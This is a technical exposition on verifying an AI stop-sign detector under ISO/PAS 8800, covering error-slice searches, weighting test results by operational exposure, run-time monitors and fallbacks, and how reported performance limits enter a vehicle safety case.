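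*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of inputs on which the model's average error exceeds its average error over all data by a chosen margin. The inputs should also be similar enough for a person to interpret the group. The search needs data outside the training set, because a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly and makes few errors there. The definition compares a slice with the average rather than with a safety requirement, so a detector that performs equally badly everywhere has no error slices, and a very good detector may have error slices that still satisfy SR1. The team therefore has to compare each slice's performance with the required threshold before including it in the report.

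Some methods describe images before looking for patterns of failure, and others do so afterward. According to *HiBug2* (2025), early methods grouped failed images by their similarity in a numerical representation, then had experts or captioning programs describe each group. A group that nobody can describe in words is of little use to the platform's designers. The paper's own method first tags the images with their visible attributes, then searches for combinations of tags associated with errors. It also tries to predict failing combinations that the available data do not contain. A combination of tags has the same form as a cell in Hawkins's table, so a team can add it to the input-space definition almost directly.

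Object detectors need their own methods because a single street scene may contain one stop sign the detector finds and another it misses, so the whole scene cannot be classed as a success or a failure. *VISLIX* (2025) argues that methods built for whole images are poorly suited to detection, where the object and its immediate surroundings matter most. Its system uses language models to summarise the errors in each group and lets a person inspect and query the groups. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to individual objects and their spatial relationships. It introduces a new benchmark because existing benchmarks mostly test classifiers on simple misleading cues and do not capture the spatial complexity of detection failures.

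What the team should do about a failure depends on its cause. *CB-SLICE* (2026) separates two kinds of failure using concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name and then derive the answer from them. The model may get a concept wrong, such as by failing to recognise that a sign is octagonal, or it may recognise each concept correctly but have rarely seen them together. Collecting more examples of the rare combination is an obvious response to the second kind of failure, but may not help with the first. The method requires the team to train a concept bottleneck model, which takes additional computation, and it depends on a suitable set of concepts.

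Multiple testing also affects all of these searches, but in the opposite direction, by making some groups look worse than they are. Hawkins's six features alone define 1,051 groups of one, two or three values. If a team checks each for an unusually high error rate at the 5% level, about 53 will look bad by chance even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. The team therefore needs to treat any slice it finds as a hypothesis and confirm it on new images of the same kind. Even if the search finds nothing, the detector may still perform poorly on slices that the tags do not describe or the data do not contain.

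### Redrawing the boundaries

Each cell passes, fails, or has too few tests to decide. In Hawkins's project, the undecided cells could be by far the largest group. The required list of insufficiencies shows only failures, so the team should also report which cells remain undecided.

The team can split a cell when it discovers a new feature. Suppose the detector fails 12 of 59 tests in one medium-fog cell, and all 12 involve signs shaded by trees. The team adds shade to the input-space definition and divides the cell in two. The 47 tests without shade all passed, but they do not establish that the unshaded part meets SR1, because there are fewer than 59 of them and the team chose the dividing line after seeing where the failures were. Testers who draw boundaries after seeing the results can almost always find a region without failures. The team needs 59 new images of unshaded signs in medium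 fog.

The team could instead retrain the detector on shaded signs. Retraining changes the network's parameters, which affect its output in every cell, so earlier passes apply only to the old model. If the team repeats the old tests after each round of retraining and keeps the version that scores best, it is in effect using the test set for development, and the scores become too favourable. New verification data are expensive, but old data become less useful for verification each time they influence a decision.

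The final boundary must also be simple enough to use. Passing cells may be scattered across the table, and a platform designer can do little with a list of several hundred combinations. "No more than medium fog" is a usable limit, and it covers 1,296 cells. SR1 holds throughout that region only if every cell in it either passed or is impossible in practice. If one cell failed, such as medium fog with a half-hidden sign in the dark, the team must lower the fog limit or state the exception.

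## What a stated share of the input space means

The limit "no more than medium fog" covers 75% of the cells in Hawkins's table, but probably far more than 75% of driving. If the detector's team reported only that SR1 holds for "75% of the input space", the platform's designers could not tell whether this meant 75% of the table's cells or 75% of driving. A share is meaningful only if the report states its measure, which is the rule for how much each part of the space counts.

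Hawkins's restatement of the reporting duty does not specify a measure. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as "strictly non-prescriptive" about implementation, and finds that it does not specify how developers should verify and quantify its requirements. Each project therefore has to choose its own measure.

### Cells, volume and exposure

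The rest of this section uses an invented example in which the detector fails SR1 whenever fog is high, and also whenever rain is high in the dark. High fog accounts for 432 cells. High rain in the dark adds another 108 (3 lower fog levels × 4 glare values × 3 obscuration levels × 3 damage levels). The detector therefore fails in 540 cells and meets the requirement in the other 1,188, so the fulfilled share of cells is 68.75%.

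This share depends on how the team drew the table. If it split "high" fog into "high" and "very high", the table would have 2,160 cells and the detector would fail in 972 of them. The fulfilled share would drop to 55%, although neither the detector nor the weather had changed.

Share of volume avoids the cuts by treating each feature as a continuous axis and comparing the size of the fulfilled region with the size of the whole space, but the result depends on the scale chosen for each axis. Suppose visibility ranges from 50 to 1,000 metres and "high fog" means less than 100 metres. High fog takes up 5% of the axis if the scale is metres of visibility, but 53% if it is fog density, which is about 3 divided by the visibility. Both scales describe the same fog, and nothing in the safety requirement favours either. Damage to a sign has no natural scale, and volume in pixel space is even less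 informative, because nearly all possible pixel arrays look like noise.

Share of exposure adds up the probabilities of the fulfilled cells under the operational profile. Suppose high fog occurs in 0.5% of the car's encounters with stop signs, high rain in 2% and darkness in 25%, all independently. The failing cells then cover

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.009975,

or about 1.0% of encounters, and the fulfilled share is 99.0%. The detector that meets its requirement in 68.75% of cells therefore meets it in 99.0% of encounters.

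Even this figure is incomplete without a unit. If cars drive at half speed in high fog, they record twice as many frames of each sign, so high fog makes up about 1.0% of frames instead of 0.5%. Its share of miles or hours would be different again.

### Expected misses and their severity

The platform's designers need to know how many signs the car will miss. If *pᵢ* is the share of encounters that fall in cell *i*, and *fᵢ* is the share of those encounters in which the detector misses the sign, the overall miss rate is the sum over all cells:

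expected miss rate = Σ *pᵢ* × *fᵢ*.

If the detector missed 0.1% of signs inside the fulfilled region and 50% outside it (both rates are invented), its overall miss rate would be 0.990025 × 0.001 + 0.009975 × 0.5, or about 0.60%. In 100,000 encounters, it would miss about 99 signs inside the region and 499 outside it. About 83% of the misses would therefore come from the 1% of encounters outside the region, unless a monitor recognises the conditions and the platform responds in time. Giving every cell equal weight would put the miss rate at 15.7%, about 26 times the rate for this profile.

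Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a learned model in aircraft by the same kind of sum, taken over individual inputs instead of cells. The idea comes from conventional software, where counting faults can mislead as much as counting cells. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

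That comparison treats all failures as equally bad. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assessed its first level 3 system, uses a common definition of risk as expected harm. To calculate it, the team multiplies each term of the sum by a severity *sᵢ*, the average harm from a miss in that cell:

expected harm = Σ *pᵢ* × *fᵢ* × *sᵢ*.

A rare cell can then outweigh all the ordinary ones. If a cell occurs in one encounter in 10,000, the detector misses every sign in it, and each miss does 20 times the usual harm, the cell contributes 0.0001 × 1 × 20 = 0.002. That is twice as much as the whole fulfilled region contributes at ordinary severity. It is uncertain whether fog raises the severity of a missed stop sign, since other drivers see the car later but traffic may also be slower.

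### Conditions that occur together

The figure of 99.0% depends on fog, rain and darkness being independent. If heavy rain never fell in the dark, the detector would fail in 0.5% of encounters. If heavy rain fell only in the dark and never in high fog, the detector would fail in 2.5%. The expected miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.35% to 1.35%, even with the frequencies of fog, rain and darkness unchanged. Separate records of each condition aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

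*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of lightning and storms. Either can occur without the other, but they often occur together as thunderstorms, which can do more damage than either alone. Risk models that record only logical dependencies don't capture this tendency to occur together.

Recording every dependency in Hawkins's table would take 1,727 probabilities, against 15 if the six features were independent. Wiesbrock, whose main example is automatic train operation, proposes a compromise in which engineers specify how often each value occurs and describe the important dependencies as functions, such as how temperature varies with season. An algorithm then fills in the rest as a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities at each node depend on the nodes that lead to it. The result still depends on which dependencies the engineers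 thought to include.

### Weighting test results by use

A team can estimate a failure rate in use by drawing tests at random from the operational profile and counting the failures. Counting failures in Hawkins's verification set would not give this rate directly, because the set includes extra images of extreme conditions. If half of its images came from the failing conditions in the invented example, the detector would miss 25% of the signs. Weighting each group's miss rate by its share of real encounters brings the estimate back to 0.60%.

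Wiesbrock shows the same effect with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%, which either tester could have calculated by re-weighting their results. Re-weighting changes the statistical significance of the results. Re-weighting also requires at least some tests in every group that occurs in use, because a group with no results has nothing to weight.

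Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, turned the weighted sum into a full assessment method. Their cells are small regions of numerical input, not combinations of weather and lighting:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, using a dataset that represents operation.
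3. Try random inputs in each cell to estimate how often the classifier is wrong there.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add the products, and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

They compared the result with ordinary test error and with an average that gives each cell equal weight:

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Equal weight per cell | Weighted by estimated use |
|---|---|---|---|
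| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting each cell by its likelihood raised the error rate for the points on a square because the classifier's mistakes lay near the boundary between two classes, where inputs were also common. For the digits, weighting cut the rate to about a third of its unweighted value. It made little difference for CIFAR-10. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to a flatter profile. An equal-weight average is the special case in which every cell is equally likely.

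These results show that the choice of weights matters, but they do not measure reliability in any real application. The method assumes that the dataset represents the inputs seen in operation, and Zhao and colleagues concede that developers usually collect balanced training data. They evaluated only the 170,000 MNIST cells and 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells they estimated to be most common, and gave no confidence bounds for either dataset. A team with a real application could estimate the profile from unlabelled recordings, which are much cheaper than labelled test images.

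Dong and colleagues extended the method by evaluating a random sample of cells and adding confidence bounds. They applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other objects, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, including stop signs. Weighting cells by the profile instead of equally made little difference for the underwater vehicle, whose profile was fairly flat, but changed the results for the robot. The bounds cover the uncertainty from sampling cells, but the researchers treated errors in the profile as negligible. For a stop-sign detector, an error in the estimated frequency of fog could matter more than the sampling uncertainty.

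More recent work represents this uncertainty explicitly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of cooperating language models, estimates a failure probability for each subdomain and combines these estimates using a range of possible profiles. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives bounds instead of a single estimate. If *m* of *M* logged encounters fall in a subdomain, the bounds on its expected share are *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where a larger *s* gives wider bounds. With *s* = 2, one foggy encounter in a log of 200 gives a range of 0.5% to 1.5%. If none of the 200 encounters were foggy, the upper bound would still be 1.0%.

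*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also works with sets of possible profiles. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so changing the assumed mix of the two kinds of task substantially changed its estimated reliability. The mixes were illustrative, not measured. Zhao concludes that a reliability claim must specify the users it covers. Zhao also presents a research plan for such claims, but nobody has yet validated the plan as a whole.

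The same reasoning applies to drivers. For someone living in a valley where high fog accounts for 5% of sign encounters instead of 0.5%, the invented detector's expected miss rate would be 2.8%, almost five times the original figure, even though the fulfilled region would be the same.

### Failed cells and untested cells

The invented example assumes that the team knows the result in every cell, but in practice many cells may be undecided. The team can sort cells by calculating a confidence interval for each cell's miss rate. A cell passes if its whole interval lies below the limit, fails if the whole interval lies above it, and is undecided if the interval includes the limit. A cell with no tests is undecided because its interval runs from 0% to 100%.

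Suppose the team has shown that 700 cells pass and 300 fail, leaving 728 undecided. The evidence supports "40.5% fulfilled", but a reader could take that to mean that the detector fails in the other 59.5%. Likewise, a reader could take "17.4% failed" to mean that it passes in the other 82.6%. The true fulfilled share could be anywhere from 40.5% to 82.6%, which is clear only when the fulfilled, failed and undecided shares are reported together.

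Weighting cells by exposure may narrow the gap, because untested cells are often rare. Suppose the 700 passing cells cover 97.5% of encounters, the 300 failing cells 0.9% and the undecided cells 1.6%. With the miss rates used before, the first two groups contribute about 0.55% to the overall miss rate. The undecided cells could add nothing, or as much as 1.6 percentage points if the detector misses every sign there. The total could therefore be almost 2.2%, with most of it coming from cells the team knows little about.

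Assuming the worst for undecided cells is safe but can add a lot to the estimated failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest evaluating the most common cells until they cover, say, 99% of use, and assigning a failure rate of 100% to the rest. The untested 1% would then add one percentage point to the estimate. They also mention a milder option of assigning the untested cells an average rate based on the evaluated ones. That would be hard to defend for a stop-sign detector, since the untested cells are likely to be the ones with the worst weather.

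Some of the cells that Zhao and colleagues use contain no data, so nobody has established the correct label there. For each of these cells, they run the classifier on random inputs from the cell and treat its most frequent answer as correct. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier has regions where it performs very badly. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method will record no errors there.

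Conditions missing from the table, such as snow, are harder to handle, because they have no cells to mark as untested.

### Averages that hide a failing subgroup

An overall expected miss rate can make a detector look acceptable when it fails badly in some conditions. If the 0.60% in the invented example is a share of frames, it is well under SR1's 5% limit, even though the detector misses half the frames in high fog. The failing conditions could make up almost 10% of all frames before the average exceeded the limit. SR1 as printed does not specify whether it applies to all driving together or to each condition, so a team needs to settle this before it can say where the requirement is met.

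Wiesbrock gives an example in which the subgroups are people. A train's detector is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin in one case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in two cases in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the detector misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate and 200 times as often as people with light skin. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately, weighting the remaining conditions by how often they occur for that group.

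The same problem can arise inside the fulfilled region, where the misses behind the hypothetical 0.1% rate could all occur in a single rare condition. A team therefore needs results for each subdomain as well as a total, and has to choose in advance which subdomains must meet the requirement on their own.

### What a usable record contains

A usable record has six items. The examples below use invented values, and the last column shows how much of each item ISO/PAS 8800 asks for, according to Hawkins:

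| Item | Example | Does the standard ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and threshold | SR1: detection in at least 95% of frames with a stop sign within 80 metres, in every listed subdomain | Yes, as an AI safety requirement; applying it to every subdomain is a choice |
| Region in observable terms | Visibility of at least 100 metres; no rain above 8 mm per hour in the dark | Partly: it asks for the subdomains where the system falls short |
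| Evidence and confidence | Number of tests and different signs per cell; share of synthetic images; 95% confidence per cell, not for the whole map | Partly: it asks for verification evidence, but the restatement sets no confidence level |
| Known triggers | High fog; high rain in the dark | Yes |
| Untested parts | Severely damaged signs in the dark; snow | Not in the restated list of insufficiencies |
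| Versions | Detector 3.2, camera model, training and test datasets | Not in the restated reporting duty |

The items that go beyond the restated duty follow from the problems described above. The region needs to be defined by quantities that a sensor or a weather service can supply, and a bare haze level is not one of them. Confidence levels and the share of synthetic images let readers judge how far to rely on the fulfilled region.

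If the record also states a share, it should name the measure used. For a share of exposure, it should give the unit, the source of the operational profile and any assumptions about independence. It should also include the miss rate for each subdomain, so that designers can recalculate the total for a different operational profile.

Zhao advises developers to distinguish changes to the system from changes in how people use it, since each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. A new camera or a retrained detector may change the fulfilled region. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a foggier country, the evidence about visibility may still hold, provided the signs and roads are similar, but the share of exposure and the expected number of misses will need recalculating.

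## How the surrounding system responds to a reported limit

The engineer who receives the report on fog may work for the car's manufacturer, while the team that built the detector works for a supplier. The engineer can't retrain the detector and the supplier can't decide where the car drives, so many responses need both companies to agree. According to Hawkins, verification findings can lead to refined requirements, new design measures, more data, or renegotiation of the requirements allocated to the AI system. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues applied the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle to a robot arm that has to stop when a person comes near. They advise making the correction wherever in the system it is easiest to implement correctly, and renegotiating a requirement if no suitable measure exists.

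### Improving the model or adding a second channel

Training the detector on more images of foggy signs leaves the car's operating conditions unchanged. The supplier pays for the data and the retraining, and then for new verification, because the old model's passes do not apply to the new one. Retraining also cannot restore information that fog has removed. In uniform fog with 50 metres of visibility, a sign 80 metres away keeps less than 1% of its contrast. A camera that records 256 levels of brightness would show black and white about two levels apart, a difference that sensor noise can easily hide.

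A second sensing channel can help detect people the camera-based component misses. Kurzidem and colleagues tested a person detector that missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, about 25%, in a test set with many difficult images. They traced safety-critical misses to people who were partly hidden, in unusual poses or unusually dressed. They chose several cameras at different angles to address partly hidden people, and motion detection without AI to address unusual poses. They left evaluating these measures to a later round of development.

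For stop signs, a map combined with satellite positioning is unaffected by fog, although it may lack temporary signs. The benefit of any second channel depends on whether the two channels fail together. Suppose the camera's detector misses half the signs outside its fulfilled region and the second channel misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, 5% of the signs go undetected by either channel. If the camera also misses every sign that the second channel misses, 10% go undetected. The second channel also adds false detections. If each channel reports a false sign in just under 1% of frames and the platform accepts a sign from either, the combined rate could be almost 2%, about twice what SR2 allows.

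Combining several frames from one camera is cheaper, but it has the same problem of shared failures. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that nine consecutive misses have a probability of 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million, if the frames are independent. They note that systematic errors break this assumption, for example when a person stays bent over for all nine frames. They also compare this probability, which is per group of nine frames, with a target of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. At an assumed 30 frames a second, an hour contains 12,000 such groups. If a person is always in view, the system would miss them in all nine frames of a group about 0.05 times per hour, roughly 5,000 times the target if every such miss is dangerous.

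### Restricting operation and changing the requirement

If the two companies renegotiate the requirement, as in Hawkins's example of a fog limit, they narrow the platform's ODD, and the detector no longer has to meet MLR2 in fog denser than the limit. The narrower ODD makes the platform available less often. High fog affects only 0.5% of encounters in the invented profile, but a car that sets out in clear weather may run into it halfway through a journey. The car then has to recognise the ODD boundary early enough to hand control to a driver or stop somewhere safe.

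The engineer can also slow the car in fog and relax the requirement to match. SR1's distance of 80 metres assumes the car's top speed. At half that speed, the car needs less than half the distance to stop, so the system architect might accept detection from 40 metres. Light from the sign would then pass through half as much fog, and in the uniform-fog model Hawkins's haze limit of 0.5 would correspond to a visibility of about 175 metres instead of 350. The same detector would have a larger fulfilled region, but journeys would be slower, and the risk of faster traffic running into the car from behind would need a new analysis. The lower speed justifies the shorter distance, but it would not justify lowering SR1's 95% merely because the detector cannot reach it.

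### Stating the limit in terms the vehicle can observe

The platform can use a boundary at a haze level of 0.5 only if it can estimate haze on board, or if the engineers convert the boundary into a quantity such as visibility and fit a sensor to measure it. The limit then needs a margin for the sensor's error. If the limit is a visibility of 350 metres and the sensor can read up to 20% too high, the platform has to restrict operation whenever the reading falls below 420 metres. With a less accurate sensor, it would have to restrict operation in more conditions where the detector works.

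Some reported limits depend on conditions that the surrounding system can't measure independently of the AI component. If a car's sign detector fails on severely damaged signs in the dark, the car can measure the darkness but can't assess the damage until it has found the sign. The engineers would need a map, a better detector or a restriction on all night driving.

Rejecting dark or noisy images, as in Hawkins's pre-processing step, is easier, because a program can measure brightness or noise without interpreting the scene. The model's developers can then assume a minimum image quality. But a rejected frame produces no detection. SR1 allows about nine misses in the 173 frames of one approach, so ten rejected frames would exceed that allowance unless the requirement treats them separately. The platform's designers also have to decide whether one rejected frame is enough to trigger a safe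 state. A test for darkness would let many foggy images through, since fog often makes a daytime picture bright and pale.

Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements for checking the ODD itself. Their module combines satellite positioning, camera and radar to calculate, at least five times a second, its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the car has 100 milliseconds to request a safe state, which alerts the driver and begins a controlled deceleration. If the combined confidence stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, the car enters a degraded mode with a lower maximum speed. They offer these thresholds as a proof of concept that would need more work. If both thresholds apply to the same score, the car will always request the safe state before it enters the milder degraded mode. They also require at least 99% correct classifications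 and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Ten hours at five scores a second is 180,000 scores, so the 99% requirement alone would permit 1,800 errors.

### Kinds of run-time monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide run-time monitors into three groups:

- **ODD monitors** check the stated operating conditions, usually with data from additional sensors.
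- **Out-of-distribution detectors** compare an input with the training data and reject it if it differs too much.
- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** examine the model's internal values or outputs for signs of an error. This group includes uncertainty estimates, such as the disagreement between several models given the same image.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a traffic-sign example that shows why one monitor may not be enough. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it from a handful of training images. The model may also fail to learn a third sign because of its training settings. An out-of-distribution detector is unlikely to reject the third sign if the training data contain many examples of it.

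In object detection, each confidence score belongs to a predicted box, so these uncertainty estimates don't cover a sign that the detector misses completely. To find such misses, a monitor has to evaluate the whole image, compare it with earlier frames or use another source of information.

### How a monitor changes the expected misses

In the invented example, the detector misses about 0.60% of stop signs, mostly in the 1.0% of encounters outside its fulfilled region. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the encounters outside the region and in 2% of those inside. After each alarm, the platform ignores the detector and uses a fallback that never misses a sign. For 100,000 encounters, the expected numbers are:

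| | Outside the region | Inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 998 | 99,002 |
| Misses without the monitor | 499 | 99 |
| Alarms | 898 | 1,980 |
| Misses with the monitor | 50 | 97 |

The overall miss rate falls from 0.60% to about 0.15%. The monitor raises about 2.2 false alarms for each true one, even though it is wrong in only 2% of encounters inside the region, because those encounters are much more common than encounters outside it. If the 2% applied to each frame instead, the monitor would raise 36 false alarms a minute with a camera running at 30 frames a second.

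The overall miss rate depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback misses 10% of signs, the overall miss rate is 0.43%. Almost half of these misses follow false alarms, when the system switches from a detector that finds 99.9% of signs to a fallback that finds 90%. If the fallback misses more than about 16%, the car would miss fewer signs without the monitor. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a study of monitoring for automated vehicles, reports separate, qualitative tests of two monitors but does not validate the automatic switch to a fallback, so it provides no evidence on this point yet.

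A monitor that catches 90% of the inputs outside the region may also prevent fewer than 90% of the misses there. If the detector misses every sign in the 10% of outside encounters that the monitor doesn't catch, the overall miss rate is about 0.20%, even with a perfect fallback.

### Measured performance of monitors

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor from each group on a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The 2,212 synthetic test images showed 79 runways, none of them in the training data. The detector made an error in 20.2% of the images, by missing the runway, placing its box too inaccurately or reporting a false one. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The out-of-distribution detector looked for extreme values of brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel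 values are. The model-scope monitor compared values from the detector's last internal layer with the ranges recorded for correct detections. Their results give the following rates:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 10.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% |

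Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the combination did only slightly better than chance. The model-scope monitor was the most selective, catching errors at nearly twice the rate of random rejection. The comparison is unfair to the ODD monitor, whose task is to reject images from outside the permitted approach even if the detector processes them correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

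With synthetic fog added to the images, the out-of-distribution detector rejected 40% of them in light fog, 79% in medium fog and 95% in heavy fog, so it works as a rough fog alarm. But it also rejected 19% of the original images. In the invented stop-sign example, rejecting 95% of inputs outside the region and 19% of those inside it would produce about 20 false alarms for each true one. The ODD for the runway detector requires clear weather, but the ODD monitor could not check this because the dataset contained no weather information.

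A monitor can perform better when it learns from the detector's own failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor on images labelled by whether a detector had missed anyone in them. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects the image if the two do not match. They set its threshold to give false alarms on 5% of ordinary validation images. On 2,693 ordinary test photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people in all images and 84.5% of those in the accepted images. On photographs taken in rain, snow or fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The figures for accepted images leave out people in the rejected ones, whom the platform would have to find in some other way.

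Zimmermann and colleagues also tested three standard out-of-distribution methods on the ordinary photographs. They measured how often each method ranked a random image the detector failed on as more suspicious than a random image it handled correctly. Guessing would score 50%, the three methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, and the new monitor scored 92.9%. When the detector failed on an ordinary photograph, the image was often not unusual. The new monitor must run a second large network alongside the detector, which adds a delay that the researchers leave to future work.

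A monitor can also apply an explicit rule to the detector's output over time. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) required the detector to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios in a driving simulator and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

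Both figures are uncertain. With only 31 failures, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would mean almost four false alarms for each true one in the stop-sign example. They also judged the detector by nearly the same rule that the monitor enforces, which partly explains the high detection rate. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue, but a car on the road has no independent record of what the object is. A rule about detected objects also wouldn't help if fog kept the detector from ever reporting a stop sign.

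### A battery estimator with three kinds of input

Limits are easier to state and check when the inputs are a few physical quantities. Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that uses voltage, current and temperature to estimate an electric car battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

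One proposal is to add a simpler monitor, without AI, that uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to dangerous overheating. Engineers can then assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor, which is easier to verify than the network. This works only for failures that the monitor can stop, so the network must still avoid the others.

Skoglund and colleagues took an existing network that performs well at 25 °C and bases each estimate on 300 consecutive readings. It was trained on six discharge cycles of one type of lithium-ion cell. They simulated a permanent fault by fixing a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge, then compared the new estimates with the originals. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature. When bits were fixed at 0, temperature was the most distorted input but affected the estimates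 the least, so the size of an input error was a poor guide to its effect.

The effect also depended on how full the battery was. The network receives readings scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as 64-bit numbers. Fixing the 11th bit at 1 doesn't change a reading of 0.8 but turns 0.4 into 1.6. In the voltage reading, this fault began to cause significant errors when the charge fell below about 44%. A range check would catch 1.6. If the same bit is stuck at 0, however, a reading of 0.8 becomes 0.2, which is still within the range. Detecting that fault requires comparing the reading with another sensor or with readings from before the fault.

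Skoglund and colleagues did not map where the estimator is accurate enough, but a report could state its limits in degrees, volts and amperes. To take an invented example, it could say that the evidence covers only discharging at cell temperatures from 20 to 30 °C. The car could check both conditions with a thermometer and the direction of the current. Battery age also affects capacity, but it would be harder to cover because it is not among the inputs. Range checks test each reading separately, while each estimate depends on a sequence of 900 numbers, so an unfamiliar pattern of driving could pass every check. Skoglund and colleagues plan to evaluate the monitor in future work.

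### Field data and revised limits

Experience after release may show that a boundary is in the wrong place. According to Abbaspour and colleagues' summary, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to monitor the AI system in operation, respond to unacceptable risks and obtain new approval for a modified system before putting it back into use. Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that sets out how to respond immediately to a monitor's alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem.

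The manufacturer first has to find the failures, since a missed stop sign produces no error message. It can compare the detector's output with a map, with other sensors or with a driver's braking. After each alarm, Yang and Wang save the input, the output and the rule that was violated, and use these records to retrain the model or revise the rules. The records leave out every failure the monitor missed, so the manufacturer also needs a random sample of encounters without alarms. Someone has to check whether each of those encounters contained a sign.

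A fleet can collect data on rare conditions quickly. If high fog occurs in 0.5% of encounters, it takes about 11,800 encounters on average to obtain 59 in high fog. A thousand cars that each pass 20 stop signs a day would reach that total within a day, though the 59 in high fog might all come from one region. But if the platform keeps automated cars out of high fog, they will gather no driving data there. The manufacturer could instead run the detector while a person drives, without letting it control the car.

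Tightening a limit takes less evidence than relaxing it. Suppose the report permits driving down to a visibility of 100 metres, and field data contain one random frame from each of 40 signs seen at 100 to 150 metres. The detector missed six of them. If its true miss rate were 5%, six or more misses would occur only 1.4% of the time, so the engineer has good reason to raise the limit to 150 metres immediately. Lowering it again would require a corrected detector and a full set of new tests. Until every car has received the update, the manufacturer must track which detector each car is running and which limit applies to it.

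## How the report is used in a safety case

A safety case for the driving platform might contain the claim "the detector meets MLR1", with a test report as evidence. If the detector's team reports that MLR1 holds only up to a certain level of fog, the engineers can't use that claim for all driving. They have to replace it with narrower claims that together still show that the car is acceptably safe.

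### One claim becomes four

If R is the fulfilled region, the safety case needs to show that:

1. the detector meets MLR1 within R;
2. the description of R is correct;
3. the car stays within R, or the platform catches departures in time;
4. the remaining risk is acceptable.

The detector's supplier can support the first claim and part of the second, but the other two need evidence from the platform's designers.

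| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets MLR1 within R | Enough independent tests in each subdomain of R | An average hides a failing subdomain, or test images leaked into the training data |
| The description of R is correct | Measurements that link the test conditions to quantities the car can observe | Real fog affects images differently from test haze, or the camera changes |
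| The car stays within R, or the platform catches departures | Operating restrictions, and tests of the run-time monitor and its delay | Fog thickens faster than the platform can react, or the same image misleads both monitor and detector |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Expected misses inside and outside R, their severity, and a limit for the whole vehicle | The operational profile is wrong, or nobody derived the limit |

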